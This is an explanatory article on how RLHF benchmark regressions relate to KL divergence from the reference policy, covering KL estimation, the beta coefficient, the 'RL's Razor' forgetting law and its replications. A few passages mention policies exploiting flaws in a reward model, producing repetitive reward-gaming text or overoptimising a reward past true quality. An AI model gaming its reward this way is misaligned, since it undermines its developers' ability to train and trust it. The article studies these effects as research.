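# How benchmark scores change with KL divergence from the reference policy in RLHF

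## What KL divergence and benchmark regressions measure in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. It makes models more useful to users, but it can also make them worse at tasks it wasn't meant to affect, such as translation or answering questions about a passage. Researchers call this loss of general ability the alignment tax. To limit it, and to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward, developers usually penalise the model for moving away from a frozen earlier copy of itself. They measure how far it has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a statistical measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

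The KL penalty is based on the assumption that a model with a small KL divergence from the reference policy has largely kept its earlier capabilities. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption explicitly. Some researchers argue that skills missing from the training data can decay whatever the limit on KL, while others find that large models lose so little that the question hardly matters. Settling the disagreement requires measuring the KL each model reached and the change in its test scores, and both measurements are easy to misread.

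*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first teach a pretrained model to follow instructions, usually by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. They then collect people's preferences between responses and train a reward model to predict those preferences by giving each response a single score. In the last step, the language model generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO or GRPO adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses the same loop but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer.

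The model being trained is usually called the *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. The frozen copy is the *reference policy*. In most RLHF work, it is the SFT model at the start of reinforcement learning.

### The objective and its KL term

Write π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy. The standard RLHF objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

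where β (beta) is the KL coefficient, the weight of the penalty. For a prompt x, the KL term is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ], over responses y drawn from π

For a given prompt, the KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference, taken over responses that the policy writes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it is never negative. Researchers then average over a set of prompts, so a KL figure depends on which prompts they used.

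KL divergence is not symmetric, and its two directions can give very different values. The formula above gives the *reverse* KL, which averages over the trained policy's own responses, while the *forward* KL averages over the reference policy's responses. Suppose that the reference answers some prompt with a table one time in ten, and that training cuts this to one time in a million while leaving the other responses in their old proportions. The reverse KL is then about 0.11 nats and the forward KL about 1.06. If training instead raises a one-in-a-million response to one in ten, the two values are swapped. Lambert notes that reverse KL is large where the new model puts substantial probability on text that was unlikely under the reference. It gives little weight to responses that the model has stopped producing, which is a drawback when measuring forgetting. Papers on forgetting use both directions,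 so a KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one it reports.

Nobody can compute either quantity exactly for a modern language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. Researchers instead estimate the reverse KL by sampling. The policy generates a response, both models compute the log-probability of each token in it (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the difference between the two totals is a one-sample estimate. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is right on average but very noisy, and that the estimate from a batch can even be negative. Many software libraries therefore use a correction that John Schulman proposed in 2020, which keeps every estimate at or above zero. Amini and colleagues prefer to compute the exact KL over all possible next tokens at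 each position in a sampled response, and they prove that this never increases the variance. In their tests, which steered the small model GPT-2 towards positive film reviews, this made the estimates much steadier. The noise in KL estimates is reason enough to treat small differences between published values with some suspicion.

### Per token and per response

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the KL of a whole response equals the expected sum of the KLs at its tokens, as Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) set out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) uses this identity to define KL for sequences.

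Papers report both per-token and per-response KL, and the per-response figure is larger by a factor of the response length in tokens. A policy that averages 0.05 nats per token over responses of 200 tokens has a KL of 10 nats per response. The per-token figure looks negligible, since the policy typically gives each token it writes about 5% more probability than the reference does. Over 200 tokens, that 5% compounds to a factor of about 22,000. One paper's per-token figure therefore can't be compared directly with another's per-response figure.

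A second, less obvious problem is that if training makes responses twice as long, per-response KL doubles even when per-token KL stays the same. RLHF often lengthens responses, so part of a rise in KL may come from length alone. Conversely, in older experiments on short text, a modest per-response KL can correspond to a large per-token KL. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), the OpenAI paper that brought RLHF to language models, used KL targets of 6 nats for one task and 10 for another, on continuations of only 24 tokens. Those targets equal 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. The second is about eight times the per-token KL in the 200-token example, although both come to 10 nats per response.

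### How far is a nat?

Best-of-n sampling gives a feel for the scale. It involves no training: draw n responses from the reference policy, score them with the reward model, and keep the best. The procedure amounts to a new policy, whose KL from the reference is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16, and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Because it grows logarithmically with n, a best-of-n policy could reach a KL of 10 nats only if n were about 60,000 or more.

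For years researchers quoted the best-of-n formula as the exact KL. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound and that the actual KL can be much lower. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Always returning the good output gives a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Selection can't exceed that however many samples are drawn, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close when n is not too large and each possible response is improbable, as with long free-form text, but loose when a few answers have most of the probability.

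Against this yardstick, RLHF runs often travel a long way. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) reports discarding PPO runs that ended with a KL above 20, because larger values had gone together with repetitive text that exploited the reward. (That can only be a per-response figure. At 20 nats per token, each token would be hundreds of millions of times more probable than before.)

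### Beta is a setting, realised KL is a result

Many papers report β but not the *realised KL*, which is the KL that the trained model actually reached. Within one set-up, a larger β normally means a smaller KL. But β does not measure distance, and converting it into a distance requires much more information.

The RLHF objective subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward, so β is measured in reward per nat and its effect depends on the reward's scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's output, then used a β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. A β of 0.1 would be a different penalty if the reward were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or if it came from an unscaled reward model. Notation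 also varies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) multiplies the reward by β where most papers divide by it, so a large β in that paper means a weak penalty.

The starting model still matters once the units are fixed. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, applies this to a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Before rescaling, the probability of every right answer is multiplied by e^(1/β) and that of every wrong answer is unchanged, so the odds of success are multiplied by e^(1/β) and the log-odds rise by exactly 1/β.

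Take a model that is right 20% of the time, and a β of 0.5. The odds start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. The factor is e², about 7.39, which brings the odds to 1.85 and the success rate to about 65%. If p₀ is the old success rate and p the new one, the KL is

p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

which here comes to about 0.47 nats per response. Running the same β through the same formulas from other starting points gives quite different distances:

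| Success rate of the reference policy | Success rate at the optimum, β = 0.5 | Realised KL (nats per response) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.08 |
| 20% | 65% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 88% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 0.06 |

In Dymetman's calculation, the same KL penalty coefficient β produces KL divergences that differ by a factor of eight across models. The weakest models barely move from the reference policy because they have so few right answers to amplify, and the strongest barely move because they have so little left to gain. Dymetman also calculates the β needed to reach a given success rate. To reach 90%, a model that starts at 10% needs a β of 0.23, while one that starts at 50% needs 0.45. He concludes that β has no transparent meaning across models and that naming the target success rate would be clearer.

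As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy with all wrong answers removed, and its KL approaches a ceiling of −log p₀, which is 1.6 nats for the 20% model. Real training can exceed this ceiling. A policy that has collapsed onto one right answer also scores 100%, but its KL is the negative logarithm of that answer's probability under the reference policy, which may be far larger than −log p₀. Dymetman found this kind of collapse in a toy model with 27 possible outputs, nine of them right. At a β of 0.1, 97% of the probability sat on one sequence. This happened because the toy policy could not represent the optimal one, and he argues that real language models often can't either.

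The 1/β rule also holds only for the plain objective. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of sampled responses, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that repeated GRPO updates lead to a different end point, which still depends on both β and the starting success rate.

Training also rarely reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds ended at "quite different values" of KL. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports the same for models of different sizes. Implementation matters too. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined where the KL estimate enters the computation. Adding the plain log-ratio to the training loss, instead of subtracting it from the reward, gives a gradient that is zero on average, so in expectation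 the penalty has no effect at any β. A paper could therefore correctly report a β of 0.1 for a run that had no effective penalty.

Training loss is not a substitute for measuring KL divergence. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, β plays a role similar to that of the KL penalty coefficient in RLHF. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) compares pairs of runs whose β differs threefold, with learning rates adjusted to compensate. The two runs in each pair end with similar losses but different KL divergences.

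### Fixing beta or fixing the distance

The simplest practice is to choose β, hold it constant and accept whatever KL results. Ziegler and colleagues wanted runs they could compare, so for some experiments they chose the KL and let β vary. Their controller repeats two steps throughout training:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, cut off at −0.2 and +0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

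Suppose the target is 10 nats and the policy has drifted to 15. The relative error is 0.5, the cut-off reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the policy is at 9 nats, β falls by 1%. These small corrections accumulate until the KL settles near the target. Because the experimenter sets the target and the controller adjusts β, it makes little sense to report a single β for such a run. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* used a more elaborate controller to hold KL at 0.15 across model sizes. For one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the median β needed to do this ranged from 0.09 to 0.20, depending on the lie detector's sensitivity.

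Adaptive KL controllers can fail, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), where a PPO run with an adaptive KL coefficient starting at 0.05 began to lose reward midway through training. By then, the policy had moved far from the original, and the KL penalty had grown large enough to dominate the reward.

According to Lambert's 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, practice has since moved back towards a small constant β, and many recipes for reasoning models and agents now have no KL penalty. Researchers can still measure KL from the reference policy without a penalty, provided they keep the reference model. Lambert shows a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 with β at zero, in which the logged KL rises and then fluctuates while the reward climbs.

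### What counts as a regression

A *benchmark regression* is a fall in score, relative to a stated earlier model, on a test that was not the target of training. Whether a score counts as a fall can depend on which earlier model is used. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise news articles and scored them with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a summary written by a person. The pretrained model averaged 20.6 without fine-tuning, and a supervised model averaged 31.1. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 28.7, which is 8.1 points above the pretrained model but 2.4 points below the supervised one. Neither difference is strictly a regression, because summarisation was the target of training, but the choice of baseline affects regressions in the same way. Starting reinforcement learning from the supervised model gave an average of 31.6, slightly above both baselines.

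The baseline for a benchmark regression is usually either the pretrained model or the SFT model. A drop from the pretrained model, which is how OpenAI described InstructGPT's regressions, includes any drop caused by SFT. A drop from the SFT model isolates the reinforcement learning stage, and if the SFT model is also the reference policy, the drop covers the same part of training as the KL. If the drop is measured from the pretrained model but the KL from the SFT model, a model at zero KL can already show a regression.

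The prompt can shift the result as much as the baseline. A few-shot prompt includes several solved examples before the question, while a zero-shot prompt includes none. Pretrained models depend on these examples because without them they may not treat the text as a question. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. The base model supplies the right name, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences. A zero-shot test may give the base model a lower score because of the extra text, which would understate what it knew and hide a later loss of knowledge.

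Scoring programs add to this by reading only part of the output. In Shah and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the checker takes the answer from a "boxed" marker in the response and compares it with the correct one, so a model that solves the problem but writes the answer outside the box gets no credit. Some measured regressions are therefore changes in format, which matter to users much less than lost ability, or not at all.

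When a judge replaces an exact check, the measured change also depends on the judge. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared an image generator trained with reinforcement learning against the best of 16 images from its base model. People rated the trained model 5.5 points ahead. On the same set of images, an automatic judge built on object detection measured a gap about twice as large, and one built on a vision-language model measured none. The study measured a gain in image models, but a judge's bias can inflate or erase a loss in the same way.

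Finally, benchmark scores are noisy. On a test of 500 questions, a model that gets 70% right has a standard error of about two points, and the difference between two such models has a standard error of about three points if their errors are independent. A two-point regression on a single run is therefore weak evidence that the model got worse. Shah and colleagues average 32 sampled answers per question over three seeds, which removes much of the randomness from generation and some from training, but not the randomness from which questions are on the test. Bhatnagar resamples the prompts and compares both models on the same ones each time. This pairing makes the difference less noisy because a hard question tends to be hard for both models.

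### Three kinds of plot

Published plots of benchmark scores have one of three quantities on the horizontal axis. β is a common choice because the experimenter sets it. Within a single set-up, such a plot can show whether a stronger penalty goes with a smaller drop in score. For the reasons above, its slope does not carry over to another reward model, starting model or codebase.

Plotting score against training steps shows when the score dropped, but two runs at the same step may have very different KL from the reference policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* plots reward and KL against steps in separate panels, so a reader has to match the curves by eye. Together, the panels show that PPO without KL control reached a higher reward than the paper's own method, but at a much higher KL.

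Only a plot of score against realised KL directly shows how loss of skill relates to distance from the reference policy. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues plotted reward against KL alongside an estimate of the best reward attainable at each distance. Amini and colleagues compare their estimators by how often the resulting models lie on the frontier between reward and KL. The score in these plots is the reward or a win rate against the reference policy, so they show how that score changes with KL, and sometimes where overoptimisation sets in, meaning that the measured reward keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving. Showing the loss of other skills requires a held-out benchmark on the vertical axis, and readers can interpret the distance only if the paper gives the direction of the KL, its unit and the prompts used to measure it.

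## The view that skill loss follows KL divergence

If a single number gave the amount a model had forgotten, developers would not have to retest every skill after every training run. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that forward KL comes close to being that number. They call their finding an "empirical forgetting law": when a model learns a new task, its loss of other skills depends on

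average of KL(π₀ ‖ π), over prompts from the new task

where π₀ is the model before training and π the model after it. The attraction is practical. Nobody can list all the skills of a large language model, but anyone training it has the new task's prompts to hand. The claim is also rather surprising, because a model's answers to chemistry questions could presumably change a great deal without any effect on its programming. Shenfeld and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026 with the claim undiluted: according to the abstract, KL determines the degree of forgetting.

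### The language-model experiments

Shenfeld and colleagues found the law by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on one new task at a time (mathematics problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools). For each task, they trained one group of models with SFT and another with GRPO, on the same prompts. The SFT models learned mathematics from DeepSeek R1's solutions and chemistry from GPT-4o's answers, using only those with a correct final answer. The GRPO models received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. β was zero, so the objective did not penalise moving away from the starting model, and the KL values are the distances the models actually moved.

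Hyperparameters affect this comparison, since a model trained by SFT with a low learning rate forgets little but also learns little. The team therefore trained dozens of models. Their published grid allows 80 combinations of learning rate, schedule, batch size and training length for SFT, and 10 combinations for GRPO. They tested prior skill on six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), IFEval (explicit instructions, such as a word limit) and HumanEval (short programs).

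As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on tests of prior skills stayed almost flat under GRPO but fell under SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain in accuracy came with a sharp loss of prior skills. The researchers found the same difference between the methods when they trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers.

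Some of the lost points could have come from changes in format, such as a right answer in the wrong place. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the original model. On a scale where 1 means that the same paragraphs remain neighbours, a GRPO model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar new-task accuracy scored 0.56. SFT had evidently changed more than the format of answers, though a changed representation does not necessarily mean that a skill was lost.

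The evidence for this view comes from plotting forgetting against forward KL for the different methods together. A quadratic curve through the language-model results has an R² of 0.71, so it accounts for 71% of the variance in forgetting, which is a strong relationship for such noisy quantities. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to errors in estimating KL and accuracy, and note that the residuals average zero. But residuals from an ordinary least-squares curve with a constant term always average zero, so this doesn't rule out a second, unmeasured influence on forgetting.

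They also added two algorithms to the chemistry experiment to find out why GRPO moved less. One sampled answers from the current model and trained only on the right ones, and it behaved like GRPO. The other, SimPO, learns from fixed examples of right and wrong answers, and it behaved like SFT. The on-policy algorithms reached a given accuracy at a much smaller KL. Other researchers dispute whether small KL is why RL forgets less.

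### Hundreds of runs on a toy problem

Reinforcement learning on a language model takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times to convergence, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version with a three-layer network and two sets of small pictures. Shown a handwritten digit, the network had to answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. Shown a picture of clothing from FashionMNIST, it had to identify the garment. They pretrained the network on 500 pictures from each set, fine-tuned it on the digits alone, and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing.

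Under the parity rule, called ParityMNIST, every picture has five right answers, so many different policies can score 100%, much as many different texts can answer the same prompt. One SFT variant labelled all even digits 0 and all odd digits 1. Another split the even digits between 0 and 4 and the odd digits between 1 and 5. GRPO rewarded any answer of the right parity, without specifying how often the network should give each one.

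In the toy experiment, all the methods fell on a single curve of forgetting against forward KL, with an R² of 0.96. The two SFT variants had different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting, but forgot the same amount at the same KL. For language models the R² was 0.71, although summaries sometimes quote the 0.96 as if it applied to them.

The toy was also cheap enough for a contest between predictors, each with its own quadratic fit:

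| Predictor of forgetting | R² in the toy |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The Fisher-weighted measure counts a change in a weight more heavily if the old task is sensitive to that weight. It uses pictures from the old task, which forward KL does not need, but still predicts forgetting much less well. One output measure, plain L2 distance, does slightly worse than two of the three weight measures. Shenfeld and colleagues also considered the sparsity of the updates, but traced it to the rounding of small changes in bfloat16, a low-precision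 number format. Training in float32 removed the sparsity and gave the same performance.

Forward KL predicts skill loss only slightly better than reverse KL, which is encouraging for RLHF because its penalty uses reverse KL. An idealised case shows how the difference might arise. Suppose the pretrained network gives each of five right labels a probability of 0.2, and SFT then concentrates on one of them. When the other four labels together keep 1% of the probability, the forward KL is 3.2 nats and the reverse KL is 1.5. When they keep 0.1%, the forward KL rises to 5.0, but the reverse KL rises only to 1.6, close to its ceiling of log 5.

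The toy results comprise about 500 runs per method, but these include checkpoints saved during training. The listed settings (15 learning rates, two schedules, one or two epochs) give 60 separate runs, with about eight checkpoints from each. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, so the margins of ±0.01 on the KL figures probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. An analysis of single training steps is perhaps more persuasive. Steps that produced a larger change in KL on the digits were also more closely aligned with the direction that increases loss on the clothing.

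### The same algorithm with different labels

A correlation leaves open whether a large KL does the damage or merely accompanies whatever does. Shenfeld and colleagues approached this by keeping SFT as the algorithm and changing the labels. For each picture of a digit, they calculated the distribution over labels that was always right and otherwise as close as possible to the pretrained network. The solution is the network's own output with the wrong labels struck out and the rest rescaled, which is also the policy that the RLHF optimum approaches as β shrinks to zero. (Strictly, the forward KL to this distribution is infinite, because the network gave the wrong labels some probability. The solution minimises the finite part.)

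They then drew labels from this "oracle" distribution and trained networks on them with ordinary SFT. These networks forgot less than those trained with GRPO and had the best trade-off of any method. In a distillation test, they ran SFT on labels generated by a GRPO-trained network, and the student matched its teacher on both tasks, within noise.

These two results are strong evidence against the idea that SFT is destructive in itself. SFT caused much more forgetting than GRPO with arbitrary labels, about the same with labels from a GRPO teacher, and less with oracle labels. If the algorithm determined the amount of forgetting, changing the labels should not have reversed the ranking. The tests don't completely isolate the effect of KL, though. Oracle labels match much of what the network already predicts, so they also require smaller corrections and preserve more of its uncertainty. Both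 tests also used only the toy setup.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested a rough language-model counterpart to the oracle. They sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, discarded the wrong ones and ran SFT on the rest, a method they call Self-SFT. With unlimited samples, this would be the oracle's method. Llama 3.2 1B, trained this way on MMLU questions, lost an average of 34.6 points on other tests at a forward KL of 39.3. With GRPO, it lost 0.3 points at a KL of 4.1.

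This is consistent with the KL view, since the model that forgot more had also moved further. But it shows that training on the starting model's own responses doesn't guarantee that a model stays near it. Five responses may be too few to represent the model's full range, in which case repeated SFT will favour those texts over equally good alternatives.

### Why policy gradient tends to stay close

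Shenfeld and colleagues also present a theorem about policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO. It applies to tasks where the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under certain assumptions, policy gradient converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀) among those that the model can represent and that always succeed.

The proof treats training as two alternating steps. The first is to sample from the current policy p and keep only the right answers. Let S be the set of right answers and p(S) the probability of giving one of them. Any policy q that gives only right answers then satisfies

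KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p restricted to S) − log p(S)

The last term does not depend on q, so the closest successful policy is p restricted to S, which is what the filter produces. The second step fits the model to the filtered answers as closely as its parameters allow. Results in information geometry show that repeating the two steps leads to the successful policy nearest the starting policy.

The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that there are finitely many responses, that the model's possible policies form an exponential family (a mathematically convenient class of distributions), and that at least one of those policies always succeeds. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family. Read strictly, the assumptions also conflict, because an exponential family with full support gives every response some probability, including wrong ones, so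 the theorem makes sense only as a statement about a limit.

The proof also requires each fitting step to be complete or nearly complete, whereas policy gradient in practice takes one small step and then samples again. This difference can change which policy training reaches. Suppose a model has one adjustable score per answer and starts with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 on two right answers and 0.7 on a wrong one. The nearest successful policy keeps the two-to-one ratio between the right answers. Under exact policy gradient with very small steps, the score of each right answer rises in proportion to its current probability, so the ratio grows. When the success rate reaches 99%, the likelier right answer has about 93% of the probability, compared with 66% if the ratio had stayed at two to one.

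That policy is about 1.35 nats from the starting policy, while the nearest policy with the same success rate is 1.14 nats away. SFT on labels that always gave the rarer correct answer would end about 2.2 nats away. So in this example, plain policy gradient doesn't reach the closest solution but ends much closer than SFT on those labels, and explaining the experiments requires only this weaker tendency.

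Even the full theorem would not establish the forgetting law. It concerns minimising reverse KL, while the best predictor in the toy setting was forward KL. More importantly, it describes where training ends up and does not cover old skills. Only the experiments support the step from a small KL to little forgetting.

### From checkable answers to RLHF

All three language-model tasks in *RL's Razor* had answers that a program could check. None of these experiments includes a learned reward model, which RLHF usually relies on and whose mistakes the policy can exploit. The models were also small. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry SFT runs with 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and found the same trade-off between learning and forgetting, but they did no matching RL runs and say that behaviour at frontier scale remains unknown.

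A combined score for prior skill also hides differences between tasks, because a model can lose much more skill on some than on others at the same KL value. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct on synthetic news articles. The model lost 25.4 points on hard mathematics and 14.9 on IFEval, but only 1.4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A developer who could predict the average loss perfectly from KL would still not know the loss in mathematics.

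Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied models closer to those RLHF produces. They used GRPO to train a Mistral model and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, on a safety reward for harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward for harmless ones. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and plotted both rewards against the per-token KL from the model before fine-tuning.

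Both rewards fell as KL grew, though less in the larger models. At around 0.3 nats per token, the helpfulness reward nearly collapsed in all of them. Over a 200-token response, that is 60 nats, three times the level at which the style-control study mentioned earlier discarded its PPO runs. (The method limits what this report calls reverse KL, although Sabbaghi and colleagues call it forward KL.)

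These curves plot a reward that the model had recently been trained to increase, so they show how later fine-tuning erodes the results of RLHF. They support the forgetting law less than they seem to, because they don't show what RLHF does to older skills, as a benchmark curve would. For ordinary benchmarks, Sabbaghi and colleagues give scores before and after fine-tuning but don't plot them against KL. The GRPO-trained Mistral lost 7.9 points on HumanEval and 0.8 on MMLU, and gained 3.6 on IFEval.

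Their results also show that the loss of reward depended on how the model was trained before fine-tuning, not on KL alone. Their training method, FRPO, maximises the lowest average reward that any policy within a given KL could have. In practice, it penalises low-reward responses more heavily. When they fine-tuned FRPO-trained and GRPO-trained versions of Mistral under 48 settings, the FRPO versions generally kept more of their safety reward across the range of KL.

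### Replications and failures to replicate

Chen and colleagues tested the law directly and found a weaker fit. They measured forward KL on 100 examples for two small models, each trained on three tasks with SFT, Self-SFT and GRPO. The correlation between KL and the average loss on other tasks was 0.52, which gives a straight-line fit an R² of about 0.27.

Much of the correlation's weakness comes from pooling the tasks. For Llama 3.2 1B, SFT on Countdown, an arithmetic game, gave a KL of 1,255 and a loss of 24.2 points, while SFT on IFEval gave a KL of only 61 and a loss of 26.2 points. KL values as large as these must be per response, so differences in response length may contribute. When calculated separately for each task from the published table, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, with six trained models per task. KL therefore tracked skill loss much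 better within a task than across tasks, and the number of benchmark points lost per nat varied.

Even within a task, much of the agreement between KL and skill loss comes from the wide gap between GRPO and the two more harmful methods, SFT and Self-SFT. KL was a poor guide to which of those two did more harm. When Chen and colleagues compared them, the model with the larger KL had lost less skill in four of six cases.

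A harder test is whether KL predicts which runs forget more when all of them use reinforcement learning. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, ran GRPO on mathematics with two optimisers, AdamW and Muon, which convert gradients into weight changes in different ways. They found that forward KL was more closely associated with forgetting than the learning rate or the accumulated size of the weight changes. This supports the ranking of predictors in the toy setting, but there was very little forgetting to predict. At the chosen learning rates, their 1.2-billion-parameter models' prediction loss on held-out pretraining text rose by 0.008 to 0.040. Across eight comparisons, which included two Qwen3 models, the average score on six benchmarks changed by less than a point, and it rose in six of the comparisons.

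In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that earn more reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B-Instruct on Countdown and tracked its HellaSwag score. With evolution strategies, the score fell as KL rose, ending about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, the score stayed stable over a broader range of KL and showed no association with it. The two methods evidently did not follow the same curve, as SFT and GRPO had in the toy experiment. This is a counterexample to a universal law, but with one model and one test of prior skill, it is weak evidence for any broader claim.

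Training on documents gives the least consistent results. Padmanabhan and colleagues calculated eight correlations between KL on the training documents and losses on IFEval or mathematics, for two models and two sets of documents. Five were positive and three negative, ranging from −0.55 to 0.54. Each was based on only six points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level. The study didn't find the law, but it could easily have missed it with so little data.

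Two other apparent contradictions depend on what the researchers measured. In *CRAFT* (2026), forgetting fell as KL rose across 11 tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.65. But the paper measured KL before merging each update into a shared component. The merge gave less weight to updates with a larger KL, so the finished model had moved less than the recorded KL suggests. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found almost identical drift in two models that retained 83% and 95% of their earlier performance, but it measured drift by maximum mean discrepancy, not KL.

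Other papers show how quickly the idea spread, but they should not count as replications because they build on the law without testing it independently. *GFT* (2026) uses average KL as a stand-in for forgetting, and its benchmark scores rank its methods in a roughly similar order to KL. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) adopts the law as a formal assumption in its theory.

A more basic objection concerns the choice of prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on a series of recent tasks and found substantial forgetting under reinforcement learning. They also prove a bound on the loss. For a reward between 0 and 1, it amounts to

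change in average reward on the old task ≤ √(KL / 2)

where KL is the forward KL per response, measured on prompts from the old task. A KL of 0.02 nats limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 points and rules nothing out, so the bound offers no protection at the distances common in RLHF.

Luo and colleagues argue that KL on the new task can replace KL on the old one only when the two tasks are close enough. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on the new task still predicted much of the drop in scores on unrelated benchmarks, even though chemistry questions and programming problems do not look close. They say they have no mechanistic explanation for this.

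## The view that no KL budget protects skills missing from the training data

The KL penalty in RLHF is an average over the training prompts. Kinds of prompts that never appear in training don't affect that average, but every update still changes weights the model uses to answer them. Some researchers conclude that a limit on KL can't protect a skill that the training prompts don't exercise, and that the only dependable protection is to keep training on data that exercises it. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on new-task prompts was linked to losses on unrelated tests, but on this view developers shouldn't count on that link outside those experiments.

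A KL budget of zero protects every skill because the policy stays identical to the reference, so "no KL budget" is too strong if taken literally. The weaker claim worth testing is that any budget large enough for useful training is too large to protect skills missing from the training data.

The argument goes back to InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF lowered the models' scores on several standard tests. A much stronger KL penalty did not fully restore the scores, but mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates restored most of them.

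### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

The team started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked model outputs, and a single 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained on those rankings, scored the policies of all three sizes. PPO then ran for 256,000 episodes, each a single response to one of about 31,000 distinct prompts, so each prompt came up roughly eight times. The KL penalty coefficient β was 0.02, but the published results don't include the realised KL, so nobody can place these models on a curve of score against KL.

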